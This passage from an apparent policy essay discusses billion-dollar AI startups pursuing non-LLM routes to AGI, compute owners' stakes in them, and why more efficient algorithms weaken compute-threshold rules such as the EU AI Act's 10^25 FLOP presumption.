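Ineffable Intelligence comes much closer to doing without a borrowed prior. The company was founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and plans to train agents by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut" and self-taught systems to a renewable one. One of his investors praises the case for scaling intelligence "without human priors". *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rent Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips from Google.

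AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants to build models that predict how physical situations develop. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) quotes his view that LLMs can't truly reason or plan "because they lack a model of the world". The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had about a dozen researchers. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that it had no product or research result of its own at the time. It is building partly on VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion weights that LeCun and some of his future staff published in December 2025. VL-JEPA connects images and video with text, so this alternative to LLMs still uses language as a source of knowledge.

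Each of these companies raised about a billion dollars. At the price assumed earlier, that would buy about 6 × 10^26 FLOP if all of it went on H100s, or about thirty times the compute used to train GPT-4. Salaries and other costs will take part of the money, but any of the three could afford the 10^25 FLOP search in the worked example. They are much smaller than the leading AI companies but much larger than the teams Byrnes has in mind. Their funding shows that investors take other routes to AGI seriously, not that any of them will work. Small groups with a few chips and no investors get less press coverage, so a list of well-funded companies doesn't show how many such groups are trying.

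Existing owners of compute have also bought stakes in the newcomers. Nvidia has invested in all three, and Google has invested in Ineffable and rents chips to it. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, helped to lead Flapping Airplanes' first funding rounds. GV's *Better Wings*, a statement explaining that investment, predicts that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster". GV has a financial interest in that prediction, although Alphabet also has a financial interest in the opposite one. Through these stakes, Alphabet could profit from a breakthrough made by a newcomer.

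An owner of hardware can also buy the newcomer. World Labs (2026), which builds models of three-dimensional space, announced in September that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, saying it needed to scale up and get "closer to the hardware". The sale still needed regulatory approval. A large company can therefore take the lead by buying the company that got there first, if the founders are willing to sell.

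Silver's approach could even strengthen the owners of large clusters, although it doesn't use their pretrained models. An agent that, like AlphaGo Zero, has to rediscover what people already know may need far more experience, and so more computation, than one that starts from a pretrained model. Compute would then matter more, and small teams would be worse off.

### Rules based on compute thresholds

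Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26. The usual reason for such rules, given by Pilz and colleagues, is that the most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models that take the most compute to train. They think oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

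A more efficient algorithm weakens this argument. In the worked example, the small developer reaches the dangerous capability with a thousandth of the EU threshold's compute. A regulator who had set a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to catch this capability under the old algorithm would have to lower it to 10^22. The new threshold would also cover ordinary academic projects, including the conversion of SpikingBrain-76B, which took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like AGI is similar, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

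Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to train the models that a new system builds on. If a system starts from Qwen3-4B's weights, a regulator could add the 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train them to the system's total. Training text written by a model is harder to account for. If a model with 100 billion active weights wrote 200 million tokens for a sample-efficient learner, the writing would take only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, too little to affect any threshold. Counting the compute used to train the model that wrote the text would make the rule cover almost every developer who uses text written by a large model.

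The evidence is mixed on whether limits on compute would slow progress. Barnett concludes that caps by themselves are unlikely to slow algorithmic innovation dramatically, because developers could have made many past innovations with little hardware. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could substantially slow gains in efficiency. Barnett counts innovations, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much compute each one saves. A cap could let a small team discover a new algorithm but limit how far anyone could scale it up.

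Oversight of large clusters would also remain useful because, even if training needed only a few chips, running millions of copies would still need millions of chips or close to it. Governments that monitored the largest data centres could notice such a deployment and intervene if it caused harm. Byrnes thinks knowing about such deployments would help only marginally, because a small developer could train a superintelligence somewhere else.

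Rules could also depend on a system's abilities, such as how few examples it needs to learn an unfamiliar skill. This would catch an efficient learner that a compute threshold missed, but regulators could test only the systems they knew about. For developers too small or too numerous to monitor, Sytsma recommends concentrating on the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the capability has spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. A supplier can refuse to make a dangerous sequence without knowing how much compute went into the model that designed it.
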